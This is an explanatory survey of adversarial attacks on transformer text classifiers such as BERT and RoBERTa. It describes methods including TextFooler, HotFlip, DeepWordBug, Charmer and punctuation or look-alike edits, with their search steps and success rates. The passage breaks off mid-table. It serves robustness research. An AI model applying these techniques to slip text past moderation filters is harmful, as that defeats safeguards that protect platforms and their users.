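# Character-level and word-level adversarial attacks on transformer text classifiers: accuracy losses on IMDB and MultiNLI

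## What is being attacked, and how is the damage measured?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Many recent classifiers use a transformer, a neural network that turns a text into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) and repeatedly adjusts each vector based on the others. These classifiers often score above 90% on standard tests, but an attacker who searches for the right small edits can change their answers on most inputs. An adversarial example is a text that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although a human reader would still give it the original label. The classifier under attack is called the victim model.

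A character-level attack inserts, deletes, swaps or substitutes single characters. A word-level attack replaces whole words, usually with near-synonyms or words that fit the context. The two can be compared on four pretrained models (BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BART) and two benchmarks (IMDB film reviews and MultiNLI sentence pairs). Nobody appears to have published a study of all four models on both benchmarks with both kinds of attack, so the comparison has to draw on partial studies, which cover BART least.

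### From pretrained model to classifier

Developers usually build such a classifier from a model that a laboratory has pretrained on a large body of unlabelled text. Pretraining uses an exercise whose answers come from the text itself, such as filling in blanked-out words. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to one task.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, set out the method that the later models follow with small changes. A special classification marker goes in front of the input, and the network computes a vector for every position. The classifier uses only the marker's final vector, C, which contains H numbers. A new layer with weights W (one row of H numbers for each of the K labels) converts C into K scores, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, softmax(CWᵀ), that sum to one. Training on labelled examples adjusts every weight in the network, including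 W, to raise the log-probability of the correct label. In the smaller of the two published sizes of BERT, H is 768, so a two-class classifier adds 1,536 weights to about 110 million. Most of what the classifier has learned about spelling and word meaning therefore probably comes from pretraining, which differs across the four models.

| Model | Pretraining task | Training text | Design | Tokenizer |
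|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | Fill in masked words; judge whether one passage follows another | Books and English Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words (about 16 GB) | Encoder | WordPiece, 30,000 pieces |
| RoBERTa (2019) | Fill in masked words, with a fresh mask each time | Over 160 GB: BERT's text plus news, web pages and stories | Encoder | Byte-level byte-pair encoding, about 50,000 pieces |
| XLNet (2019) | Predict words one after another in a random order | About 158 GB: BERT's text plus newswire and web pages | Single stack on the Transformer-XL design, no separate decoder | SentencePiece |
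| BART (2019) | Rebuild a text from a copy with missing spans and shuffled sentences | The same 160 GB as RoBERTa | Encoder and decoder | The same byte-pair encoding as RoBERTa |

Devlin and colleagues randomly selected 15% of the tokens in each text. They replaced 80% of those with a mask token and 10% with a random token, left the other 10% unchanged, and trained BERT to predict the originals. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, concluded that BERT was undertrained. They kept the masking, dropped the task of predicting whether two passages were consecutive, and trained in larger batches on about ten times as much text.

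Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, objected to BERT's use of masks because masks never occur in real inputs and BERT predicts each hidden word without regard to the other hidden words. If both words of "New York" are hidden, BERT guesses each separately, whereas XLNet can guess "York" given "New". XLNet's training maximises the average, over random orders z, of Σ log p(x at position z_t | x at the positions earlier in z). The words keep their places in the sentence, and only the order of prediction varies.

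*BART* (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) damaged the text more. It replaced spans averaging about three pieces with a single mask, masking 30% of each document, and shuffled all the sentences. An encoder processes the damaged copy and a decoder writes out the original. For classification, the same undamaged text goes into both the encoder and the decoder, and the decision comes from the decoder's final position, the only one that can draw on the complete input. This training doesn't necessarily prepare the model for attacks, because it damages whole pieces and whole sentences. None of the four recipes deliberately misspells words, though the web text in three of them must contain plenty of natural typos.

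A transformer processes text as pieces cut by a subword tokenizer, so spelling affects the model only through those pieces. A statistical analysis of a training corpus determines which pieces are available, so a common word tends to form one piece and a rare word several. A misspelt word usually splits into pieces that seldom appeared together in the model's training data. BERT's pieces consist of characters. For RoBERTa, Liu and colleagues switched to pieces made of bytes, the units in which computers store text, because such a vocabulary can encode any input without an "unknown" marker. Early experiments with bytes gave slightly worse results on some tasks. BART uses the same encoding as RoBERTa, so any difference between the two under character-level attack must come from something other than the tokenizer.

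BERT, XLNet, BART and RoBERTa have similar clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. For the large versions on MultiNLI, Lewis and colleagues list 86.6% for BERT, 89.8% for XLNet, 89.9% for BART and 90.2% for RoBERTa, while Yang and colleagues give XLNet 90.8%. Attack studies often use the smaller versions, whose clean accuracy is a few percentage points lower.

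### The two benchmarks

IMDB is a collection of 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing, each labelled positive or negative. The reviews are strongly worded, and few are lukewarm. An invented example, "I kept waiting for the story to start, and it never did", would be labelled negative. Real reviews average 215 words, according to *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which presents TextFooler, a word-level attack that became a standard point of comparison. Yang and colleagues report error rates on IMDB of 4.51% for the large BERT and 3.20% for XLNet.

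MultiNLI tests textual entailment, the relation between a first sentence (the premise) and a second (the hypothesis). *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) defines the task as deciding whether the hypothesis is true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction), or neither (neutral). In one pair from the benchmark, the premise is '"Have her show it," said Thorn', the hypothesis is 'Thorn told her to hide it', and the correct label is contradiction. The premises come from several genres, including transcribed speech, popular fiction and government reports, and crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. Papers usually report accuracy on two evaluation sets, a matched set from the same genres as the training data and a mismatched set from genres that the training data lack.

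Jin and colleagues give MultiNLI an average length of 11 words, which presumably counts only the hypothesis, since many premises are longer than that. Either way, an attacker has far fewer words to work with than on IMDB. Changing one word in a 215-word review alters less than half a percent of it, and a reader has dozens of other clues to the writer's opinion. One word in 11 is 9% of the hypothesis, and changing it may change the correct answer. In the Thorn example, replacing "hide" with "show" turns contradiction into entailment, so the classifier would be right to change its answer.

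### The attacker's problem

Jin and colleagues state the task formally. Let F be the classifier, a function from texts to labels, and let X be a text. The attacker looks for an altered text X′ such that

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε.

Sim is a function that scores the similarity of two texts between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest score the attacker may accept. Without the second condition the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could replace a positive review with a negative one. In practice Sim must be computable, so Jin and colleagues run both texts through a separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, and take the cosine of the angle between the two resulting vectors. For character-level attacks, researchers often limit the edit distance instead, which is the least number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Because neither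 quantity is a human judgement, a text can satisfy the inequality and still fail all three of Jin and colleagues' further requirements, which are that people should still assign the original label, find the meaning unchanged and find the sentence natural.

Some tests perturb text at random, without using a model's output to choose the edits. Naik and colleagues picked a random word in the MultiNLI hypothesis and either swapped two neighbouring letters or replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. On the matched set, the accuracy of one network of that period fell from 74.2% to 51.1%, while another's fell only from 73.7% to 68.3%. Neither was a transformer. In a directed search, the attacker tries an edit, checks the victim model's output, and keeps the edit if the model's confidence in the correct label falls. This repeats until the predicted label changes or the permitted edits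 run out. Random typos show roughly how much careless typing reduces accuracy, while directed search estimates the worst case. That estimate may overstate the classifier's robustness, because a failed search does not prove that no adversarial example exists. The literature uses the term "adversarial" loosely, and Naik and colleagues apply it to their random misspellings too.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. In the black-box setting of Jin and colleagues, the attacker knows nothing of the model's architecture, weights or training data, and can only submit texts, called queries, and receive predictions with confidence scores. In the white-box setting, the attacker also has the weights and can compute gradients, which show directly how strongly each word affects the prediction. A black-box attacker must find this out by trial, for instance by deleting words one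 at a time and recording how far the confidence drops. Finding the influential words and testing replacements took Jin and colleagues an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review against BERT. An attacker with no access to the target model can still build adversarial examples against their own model and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also fool the target.

### Three measures and one formula

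Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, a study of a defence, use the three measures that most of this literature reports. The first is clean accuracy. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attacker has tried to alter each one. The attack success rate is the share of attempted texts that the attacker turns into errors. Attackers attempt only the texts that the model got right to begin with, because the others are errors already. It follows that

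accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

Hou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for IMDB and attacked it with TextFooler. They report 92.3% clean accuracy, an 87.2% attack success rate and 11.8% accuracy under attack. Per 1,000 reviews, BERT classifies 923 correctly before the attack, and the attacker flips about 805 of those, leaving 118 correct. Accuracy falls far below the 50% expected from random guessing on two classes because the attacker picks each edit for its effect on this particular model.

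The formula can also be used to check published tables, since it holds exactly only when all three figures come from the same inputs. In Hou and colleagues' IMDB table, the four models without a defence match it to within a few tenths of a point, but several of the defended models do not. The widest gap under TextFooler is for a BERT trained with a defence called PGD. Its 93.2% clean accuracy and 69.2% attack success should leave 28.7% accuracy under attack, but they report 26.2%. For another defence, TA-VAT, the formula gives 30.1% and they report 28.5%. Such gaps might come from using different samples for different columns, or from mistakes in the table.

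Directed attacks are slow. At 1,134 queries a review, attacking all 25,000 IMDB test reviews would take about 28 million calls to the model, so studies usually attack about 1,000 test inputs, as Jin and colleagues did. Their BERT classifier scored 92.2% on the full IMDB test set and 90.9% on the sample they attacked. That gap is about what chance would produce, because with 1,000 inputs the 95% margin of error is roughly two percentage points when accuracy is near 10% or 90%, and three when it is near 50%.

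### Why figures from different papers are only roughly comparable

Much of the field uses TextAttack, a Python library that John Morris and colleagues released in 2020. It contains implementations of the published attacks, and its developers also distribute fine-tuned classifiers, which many researchers attack instead of training their own. Sharing code removes some accidental differences between studies, but they can still differ in which changes they allow the attacker to make. TextFooler accepts a replacement word only if its vector is close enough to that of the original word. Jin and colleagues set the minimum cosine similarity at 0.7, while Hou and colleagues, who follow TextAttack's settings, set it at 0.5. Two papers can thus report results "under TextFooler" for attacks of different strength.

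Hou and colleagues tested how much the limits on an attacker matter by varying one at a time. They attacked ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on the news-topic benchmark AG News, where its clean accuracy was 93.0%. Accuracy under attack rose from 12.7% with a minimum word similarity of 0.3 to 20.6% at 0.5, 40.1% at 0.7, and 79.0% at 0.9. It was 64.7% when the attacker could change at most a tenth of the words and 25.7% when the cap was four tenths. Raising the minimum similarity of the whole sentence from 0.2 to 0.8 changed accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

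The same model can look very vulnerable or fairly robust under the same named attack, depending on a threshold that may be reported only in an appendix. A gap of five or ten points between two models is therefore weak evidence about the models if the results come from different papers, but much stronger evidence if they come from one paper that used the same limits and test inputs for both.

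## How does changing a few characters make a classifier fail?

A transformer receives text as pieces cut by its tokenizer, and one wrong letter can change every piece of a word. In an example from *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), the tokenizer keeps "boston" whole but cuts "bosfon" into bo, #sf and #on, where # marks a piece that continues a word. In pretraining, every sentence about Boston helped shape the vector for "boston". The fragments appear in many unrelated words, so their vectors probably hold little information about the city, and the network has to infer the word from the surrounding words.

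Older classifiers looked up each word in a fixed dictionary and gave every word outside it the same "unknown" vector, so they lost all information about a misspelt word. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, observe that a dictionary covers only a tiny part of the possible letter strings, so a deliberate misspelling easily turns a word into "unknown". For instance, there are about eight billion seven-letter strings, while BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 pieces. A subword tokenizer can encode nearly any string, but the fragments it produces may be little more useful to the classifier than the "unknown" vector was.

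Classifiers that read text as single characters also have this weakness. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018) examined a classifier that builds each word's vector from its letters. After one edit, the vector was often closest to those of other words. Changing "local" to "loral" put its vector near those of "moral" and "coral", and changing "talk" to "taln" put its vector near those of "tall" and "tale". They suggest that such a network packs its vectors more densely because it must give one to any string, so a small change can more easily move a word's vector to another word's meaning.

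Misspelling a word affects a classifier's decision only if the decision depended on that word. Liu and colleagues' BERT classifier was 95.1% accurate on unaltered text from AG News, a news-topic benchmark. Their attack reduced accuracy to 3.2% when it misspelt the most influential words, but only to 54.2% when it misspelt words chosen at random. A character-level attack therefore depends heavily on finding the right words to edit.

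### Searching for the edit

HotFlip is a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose both the place and the new character. Let J be the classifier's loss, which rises as the probability of the correct label falls. The network receives each character as a one-hot vector x, a list with a 1 in the place of the character present and 0 everywhere else. Changing character a to character b moves the 1 from a's place to b's. To a first approximation, this changes the loss by

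∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾.

One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every position and every possible character. Measuring the changes exactly would take one run for each combination, or about 12,000 runs for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 60. When one change is not enough, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps several promising sequences of edits (ten in the experiments) and extends each of them. It treats an insertion as a series of changes that shift the rest of the word to the right, and a deletion as a shift to the left.

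Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed HotFlip to change up to 10% of the characters in each AG News text. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even when they counted only errors made with at least 90% confidence. With a 50% confidence threshold, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. In a text about the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the prediction from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95%).

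HotFlip was tested on a character-level network with convolutional and recurrent layers. Liu and colleagues point out that a transformer provides no gradient for a single character, because the tokenizer converts the text into tokens before the network receives it. HotFlip's character changes therefore do not apply directly to BERT, and most attacks on transformers query the model instead.

DeepWordBug, the attack of Gao and colleagues, is a simple black-box method of this sort. It scores every word for its influence and then misspells the highest-scoring ones. One of its scores compares the classifier's output F for the full text with the output after "unknown" replaces the word:

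score(xᵢ) = F(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, …, unknown, …, xₙ).

Other scores measure what the word adds to the text before or after it. To score "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant" against the text before it, the attacker subtracts the output for "This is definitely my" from the output for "This is definitely my favorite". A recurrent network processes words in order, so a single pass gives these differences for all the words. A BERT classifier would need a new query for each shortened text.

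DeepWordBug misspells a chosen word by swapping two neighbouring letters or by substituting, deleting or inserting one, so "Team" becomes "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam". Gao and colleagues report that accuracy fell by an average of 68% for a recurrent network with a word dictionary and 48% for a convolutional network that takes in characters. The larger fall for the dictionary model fits their explanation that misspellings cause errors by turning known words into unknown ones. DeepWordBug does little searching among possible edits once it has picked a word, and *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes its edit as a random typo.

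*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) tries five changes to an influential word and keeps the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The five changes, with the paper's examples for "foolish", are inserting a space ("f oolish"), deleting an inner letter ("folish"), swapping two inner letters ("fooilsh"), replacing a letter with a look-alike or a keyboard neighbour ("fo0lish"), and replacing the whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours in a published table of word vectors ("silly").

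The black-box version of TextBugger reduces the work on long documents by ranking sentences before words. It submits each sentence to the classifier separately, discards those whose predicted label differs from the document's, and starts with the sentence labeled with the most confidence. The white-box version ranks words by their gradients instead. Both versions compare the altered text with the original after each edit and end the attack unsuccessfully if the similarity falls too low.

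TextBugger mixes character-level and word-level attacks, as the change from "foolish" to "silly" shows. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list it as character-level, but *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems* (Formento, Foo and colleagues, 2023) more accurately calls it multi-level. A TextBugger success rate alone therefore doesn't show how many errors came from misspellings. The edit distances suggest that word replacements play a considerable part. Against BERT on AG News, Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured an average distance of 19.8 for TextBugger and 11.8 for DeepWordBug.

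Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) used a more thorough search in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*. The attacker tries the permitted changes to individual characters, keeps the most damaging one, and repeats until the label changes. A single well-chosen edit per text reduced the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier from 90.3% to 45.8%, which means one edit was enough to cause an error in 49% of the texts that BERT had originally classified correctly.

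The search is exhaustive only for one edit at a time, so it can miss two changes that work together but do little separately. It is also limited by strict rules listed by Abad Rocamora and colleagues: the attacker may not change the first or last letter of a word, edit the same word twice, or edit words of fewer than four characters, and may use only lower-case English letters. Even with these limits, the search is slow on long texts because the number of candidate edits grows with the number of characters.

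### Charmer

Abad Rocamora and colleagues designed their attack, Charmer, to keep most of the strength of this search with less computation. They limit the edit distance between the original text and the altered one. "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo" are each at distance 1 from "Hello", and "Haloo" is at distance 2. A swap of neighbouring letters, such as "herat" for "heart", also counts as two edits.

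Let S be the original text, Γ the alphabet and k the largest number of edits allowed. The attacker may use any text in the edit-distance ball

Sₖ(S, Γ) = {S′ : d(S, S′) ≤ k},

where d is the edit distance. A classifier is k-robust at S if it gives the same label to every text in the ball.

Charmer lists the possible single edits by putting an empty slot before, between and after the characters. "Hello" becomes _H_e_l_l_o_, which has 11 positions, and a text of |S| characters has 2|S| + 1. Filling an empty slot inserts a character, emptying an occupied position deletes one, and putting a new character in an occupied position substitutes one. With |Γ| characters in the alphabet, a single edit can therefore produce at most (2|S| + 1)(|Γ| + 1) texts. The number is smaller in practice because some edits give the same text, as when deleting either "l" from "Hello" leaves "Helo".

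For k edits, Abad Rocamora and colleagues prove that the size of the ball lies between

(|Γ|ᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / (|Γ| − 1) and (|Γ| + 1)ᵏ · (2(|S| + k) − 1)ᵏ.

For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 60, one edit can produce at most 24,461 texts. Ten edits can produce between 6 × 10¹⁷ and 10⁴⁴ texts, far too many to test.

Charmer therefore makes one edit at a time and judges each candidate by its margin loss,

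L(f(S), y) = max f(S)_ŷ − f(S)_y,

where y is the correct label, f(S)_y is the classifier's score for it, and the maximum runs over all the wrong labels ŷ. The loss is negative while the correct label leads and reaches zero when a wrong label draws level. With three or more classes, this directs the search towards whichever wrong label is closest to winning. Each round has four steps:

1. Put a test character, in practice a space, in each of the 2|S| + 1 positions in turn and record the loss. If a position already holds a space, delete it instead.
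2. Keep the n positions with the highest loss.
3. At each of these positions, try every character in the alphabet as well as the empty slot, and run the classifier on the resulting n(|Γ| + 1) texts.
4. Keep the text with the highest loss. Stop if the classifier now mislabels it, and otherwise begin another round from the new text, up to a limit of k rounds.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose n = 20 after tests on SST-2, a benchmark of short sentences from film reviews. The sentences averaged 214 positions, and keeping more than 20 brought only small gains. They set k at 10 for most benchmarks and at 20 for AG News, whose texts are longer. The alphabet contained only characters that occurred in the benchmark. In the 200-character example, these settings require 401 tests to rank the positions and 1,220 to choose the edit, about a fifteenth of the 24,461 that a full search requires. Charmer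 ranks the positions again in every round because one edit can change which other positions matter.

Charmer fooled BERT on every SST-2 sentence that BERT had classified correctly, with an average edit distance of 1.47. A single edit was enough for about 64% of them. On AG News, 98.5% of attacks succeeded, with an average distance of 3.7, and on MultiNLI every attack succeeded. Charmer doesn't necessarily find the smallest possible change, so some of these texts may need fewer edits.

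Charmer is a black-box attack, but it can need over a thousand queries per edit, so a service that limits queries could make it impractical. Charmer-Fast, a version that keeps only the best position (n = 1), still succeeded on 95.9% of the AG News texts.

Charmer's advantage over the attack of Pruthi and colleagues must come partly from looser rules on edits. On QNLI, a benchmark that pairs questions with sentences, Abad Rocamora and colleagues report success rates against BERT of 97.7% for Charmer and 17.7% for the older attack. Better search alone can hardly explain such a gap, because the older attack tests every position. With the same permitted edits and the same loss, it should find a single edit at least as damaging as the one Charmer finds.

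### Substituting pieces of words

Liu and colleagues found another way to bring gradients back into character-level attacks. A transformer provides a gradient for each piece of a word, though not for each letter. Replacing a piece in the middle of a word with another changes the word's spelling, so a search over pieces can produce the same results as a search over letters.

The white-box attack CWBA ranks words by the size of their gradients and splits each chosen word into at least three pieces. It keeps the longest available piece from each half of the word and replaces only what lies between them. Gradient descent cannot directly adjust the choice of replacement, because each piece is either chosen or not. CWBA therefore uses Gumbel-softmax to assign a probability πⱼ to each piece j in the vocabulary, and gives the transformer the weighted average Σ πⱼeⱼ, where eⱼ is the vector for piece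 j. Gradient descent can then shift probability towards pieces that cause errors, and the attacker finally samples pieces to produce the text.

The search minimises

L = L_adv + 0.1 L_vis + 2 L_len.

L_adv falls as the classifier moves towards an error. L_vis penalises new pieces that look unlike the originals, and L_len penalises changes in length. The method measures visual similarity by comparing images of the pieces in Helvetica. In a Yelp post about American football, "rock" became "robk" and "baby" became "bacy". Removing both penalties lowered accuracy under attack on AG News only from 3.2% to 2.4%, but more than doubled the average edit distance, from 17.3 to 37.8.

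When the classifier receives the finished text, its tokenizer may split an altered word into different pieces from those the attack used. For instance, the attack may assemble bo, sl and on, while the tokenizer splits the same letters into bos and lon. This happened to 31.2% of the altered words, but Liu and colleagues attribute only about a third of the failed attacks to it. It seems that a misspelt word often still misleads the classifier when it is split differently.

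Liu and colleagues count an average of only 6.1 queries per AG News text, compared with 319 for DeepWordBug. The 6.1 figure is hard to compare with black-box counts because each attempt can involve up to 300 rounds of gradient descent. The running times that Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured are a better guide to the work involved. All the attacks in the table targeted the same BERT classifier for AG News, and the table includes TextFooler, the word-level attack from Jin and colleagues, for comparison.

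| Attack | Attack success rate | Average edit distance | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 60.5% | 11.8 | 0.8 |
| TextBugger | 50.9% | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| TextFooler (word-level) | 79.0% | 53.2 | 3.8 |
| CWBA | 86.7% | 15.7 | 174.2 |
| Best single edit, repeated | 90.0% | 6.3 | 49.5 |
| Charmer-Fast | 95.9% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Charmer | 98.5% | 3.7 | 8.7 |

TextBugger tests more alternatives than DeepWordBug but succeeds less often, probably because it rejects texts that differ too much from the original. Its altered texts had an average similarity score of 0.90, against 0.78 for DeepWordBug. Liu and colleagues reported accuracy figures that imply success rates 8 to 15 points higher than those in the table: 97% for CWBA, 87% for TextFooler and 75% for DeepWordBug. They fine-tuned their own classifier, whereas Abad Rocamora and colleagues used one from TextAttack, and the attack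 settings may also have differed. The three attacks rank in the same order in both studies.

### Punctuation, look-alikes and sound-alikes

An attacker can break up a word without changing any of its letters. Formento and colleagues adapted DeepWordBug to insert a punctuation mark inside each influential word, trying every position and keeping the most damaging one. The tokenizer gives the mark its own vector, so the insertion splits the word and adds a token that isn't part of it. In one negative film review, changing "without" to "withou't" made the classifier label the review positive.

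Inserting only apostrophes and hyphens reduced BERT's accuracy from 83.8% to 17.4% on MR, a benchmark of short film reviews. TextFooler reduced it further, to 9.4%, but used about 119 queries per text instead of 75. With apostrophes only, accuracy fell to 19.6% when the attacker tested every position in a word, but only to 39.0% when the attacker chose the position at random. Inserting a comma, full stop, apostrophe or hyphen generally reduced accuracy more than inserting a letter.

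Inserted punctuation also leaves text easier to read than inserted letters do. Two people reading lists of heavily altered words aloud managed about 63 words a minute with inserted apostrophes and 7 with inserted letters, compared with 87 for the original words. The Universal Sentence Encoder, the network many of these studies use to measure similarity, gave the texts with apostrophes and hyphens a perfect score of 1. This suggests that the encoder ignores the marks, in which case requiring a minimum similarity would not limit this attack.

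Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, widened the range of edits by asking what people can still read. They argue that someone trying to get a message past a filter on social media is more likely to disguise its spelling than to search for synonyms, which requires access to the model's predictions. Their catalogue, Zéroe, contains ten kinds of edit. Nine of them turn "Adversarial attacks are harmless." into the following:

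| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the inner letters | Aadrreavsil aacttks are hmarsels. |
| Shuffle all the letters | idaAasvrler tstkaac are harmless. |
| Insert symbols or spaces | … at:ta:ck:s are h}ar}m}less. (with spaces inside the first word) |
| Remove vowels | dvrsrl ttcks r hrmlss. |
| Cut off the last letter | Adversaria attack are harmles. |
| Join words | Adversarial attacksare harmless. |
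| Hit neighbouring keys | Adverssrial attaxks are harmless. |
| Copy typos from Wikipedia's edit history | Adversarial attacs rae harmless. |
| Spell by sound | Advorcariel attaks are harmless. |

The remaining edit replaces letters with characters that look similar. Eger and Benz drew each of about 65,000 Unicode characters as a small grey image and trained a network to turn the images into vectors. The attack replaces a letter with one of the 20 characters whose vectors are closest to its own. The phonetic attack respells a word by using a pair of networks to convert it into its pronunciation and back into letters. It keeps the new spelling only if it still sounds like the original.

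Zéroe's edits are random rather than directed, but some of them sharply reduce accuracy. Eger and Benz tested RoBERTa on SNLI, an entailment benchmark similar to MultiNLI, where its clean accuracy was 90.4%. At the lowest setting, the look-alike edit targeted a fifth of the words and replaced each of their letters with a probability of one in five. RoBERTa lost more than 40% of its clean accuracy, although at most about 4% of the letters had changed. It lost no more than about 10% when words were spelled by sound, even when the attack targeted four fifths of them. Pretraining may have prepared RoBERTa better for phonetic misspellings, which are common in ordinary writing, than for words with foreign characters in the middle, which are rare.

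Many researchers dismiss character-level attacks because software can correct the spelling before the text reaches the classifier. In *RTD-Guard*, a study of detecting adversarial examples, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) repeat that such edits are "often easily filtered by spell-checkers", and they test their detector only on word-level attacks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue, however, that existing correctors succeed because of unrealistic limits on the attacker, such as a ban on inserting or deleting spaces. Experiments that lift those limits one by one can settle the disagreement.

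## How does replacing words make a classifier fail?

A word-level attack uses only correctly spelled words, so a spell-checker has nothing to correct. However, a new word may change what the sentence says, whereas a misspelt word usually keeps its meaning as long as people can still read it. The main word-level attacks differ in how they look for substitutes with the right meaning and how they decide which words to replace first.

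### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2019, ranks the words of a text by their influence on the classifier. It then replaces them one at a time, starting with the most influential, until the predicted label changes.

To measure a word's influence, the attacker deletes it and queries the classifier again. Let X be the text, X∖wᵢ the text without word wᵢ, Y the correct label, and F_Y the classifier's score for that label. If the classifier still predicts Y after the deletion, the importance of the word is

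I(wᵢ) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ).

If the deletion alone changes the prediction to another label Ȳ, the attacker also counts the rise in that label's score:

I(wᵢ) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ)] + [F_Ȳ(X∖wᵢ) − F_Ȳ(X)].

Suppose a classifier scores a review 0.9 for negative and 0.1 for positive. If deleting a word lowers the negative score to 0.7, the word's importance is 0.2. If deleting it lowers the negative score to 0.4 and raises the positive score to 0.6, its importance is the sum of the two changes, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

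The attacker drops stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them would damage the grammar. Each remaining word then goes through these steps:

1. List up to 50 words whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the vector of the original word.
2. Keep only those that are the same part of speech.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text, and reject it if the Universal Sentence Encoder scores the similarity of the whole text below a threshold ε.
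4. Query the classifier with every text that is left. If any of them changes the label, choose the one most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise, keep the replacement that most reduces the score of the correct label, and go on to the next word.

The word vectors in the first step come from Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues, who adjusted ordinary vectors to better identify synonyms. Ordinary vectors reflect the contexts words appear in, so they often place "good" near "bad". The adjusted vectors reduce this problem but don't remove every unsuitable candidate. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks? (2022)* found that the cosine similarity of word vectors cannot easily detect some types of invalid substitution.

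The sentence check removes some of the unsuitable candidates that remain. In "their computer animated faces are very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the check was on and with "diction" when it was off. Turning it off reduced BERT's accuracy under attack on MR, the benchmark of short film reviews, from 11.5% to 6.2%. Jin and colleagues do not state the value of ε. It is also unclear whether the check compares the new text with the original, as their prose suggests, or with the text as altered so far, as in their pseudocode. Comparing it with the altered text would allow small changes in meaning to accumulate.

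TextFooler altered this negative review from MR: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." It replaced three of the twelve words, changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier, a recurrent network rather than BERT, labelled the result positive. The sentence remains clearly negative because the characters are still "estranged from reality". "Contrived" is a common complaint about films, while "engineered" is closer to neutral, so the change probably removed some of the network's evidence for a negative label.

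TextFooler never reconsiders a replacement, which keeps the number of queries down. *Searching for a Search Method (2020)* compares how many queries several searches need for a text of W words with up to T candidate replacements per word. Ranking the words once and then replacing them in order takes a number of queries proportional to W × T. A search that tests every word again after each change needs up to W² × T. For a 215-word review with 50 candidates per word, the first method needs about 11,000 queries and the second up to about 2.3 million. TextFooler's average of 1,134 is lower still because its filters reject many candidates and most attacks end early. It uses about 215 of those queries to rank the words.

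### How much the order of the words matters

Jin and colleagues tested the effect of the ranking by choosing words at random instead. They replaced the same share of words, 16.7% on MR, and selected substitutes as before. BERT's accuracy on MR fell from 86.0% to 68.3% with random words and to 11.5% with ranked words, so random choice caused about a quarter of the full attack's loss. The gap was also large on AG News (80.8% accuracy with random words, 12.5% with ranked words) and on the entailment benchmark SNLI (59.2% and 4.0%).

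Two other attacks give a somewhat different picture of the ranking. One is PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, which Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, presented in the same year as TextFooler. It takes synonyms from WordNet, a large database that groups English words by meaning. Before replacing anything, the attacker tests every synonym of every word and records the most damaging one for each. Let ΔPᵢ be the fall in the probability of the correct label when that synonym replaces word i, and let Sᵢ, the word's saliency, be the fall when an "unknown" marker replaces it. PWWS replaces words in descending order of

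H(wᵢ) = ΔPᵢ × exp(Sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ).

The saliencies of two words in the same text can differ by at most 1, so the exponential term can weight one word at most e ≈ 2.7 times as heavily as another. The ratio between two words' ΔP values can be much larger. PWWS therefore ranks words mainly by how much harm replacing them with the available synonym does, whereas TextFooler ranks them by how much harm deleting them does. As a result, TextFooler wastes queries on influential words that have no harmful synonym.

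Ren and colleagues compared several ways of replacing words with synonyms on an IMDB classifier built from a convolutional network. Random synonyms reduced its accuracy from 86.6% to 45.4%. The most damaging synonyms reduced it to 10.0% when the attacker replaced words in reading order and to 5.5% in the PWWS order. The PWWS order affected the number of words replaced much more than it affected accuracy.

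The other attack, BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, *BERT-ATTACK*, 2020), ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them. The table compares its results with those for TextFooler and PWWS.

| Attack, victim and benchmark | Order of replacement | Accuracy under attack | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT, MR (clean accuracy 86.0%) | Most influential first | 11.5% | 16.7% |
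| | Random | 68.3% | 16.7% |
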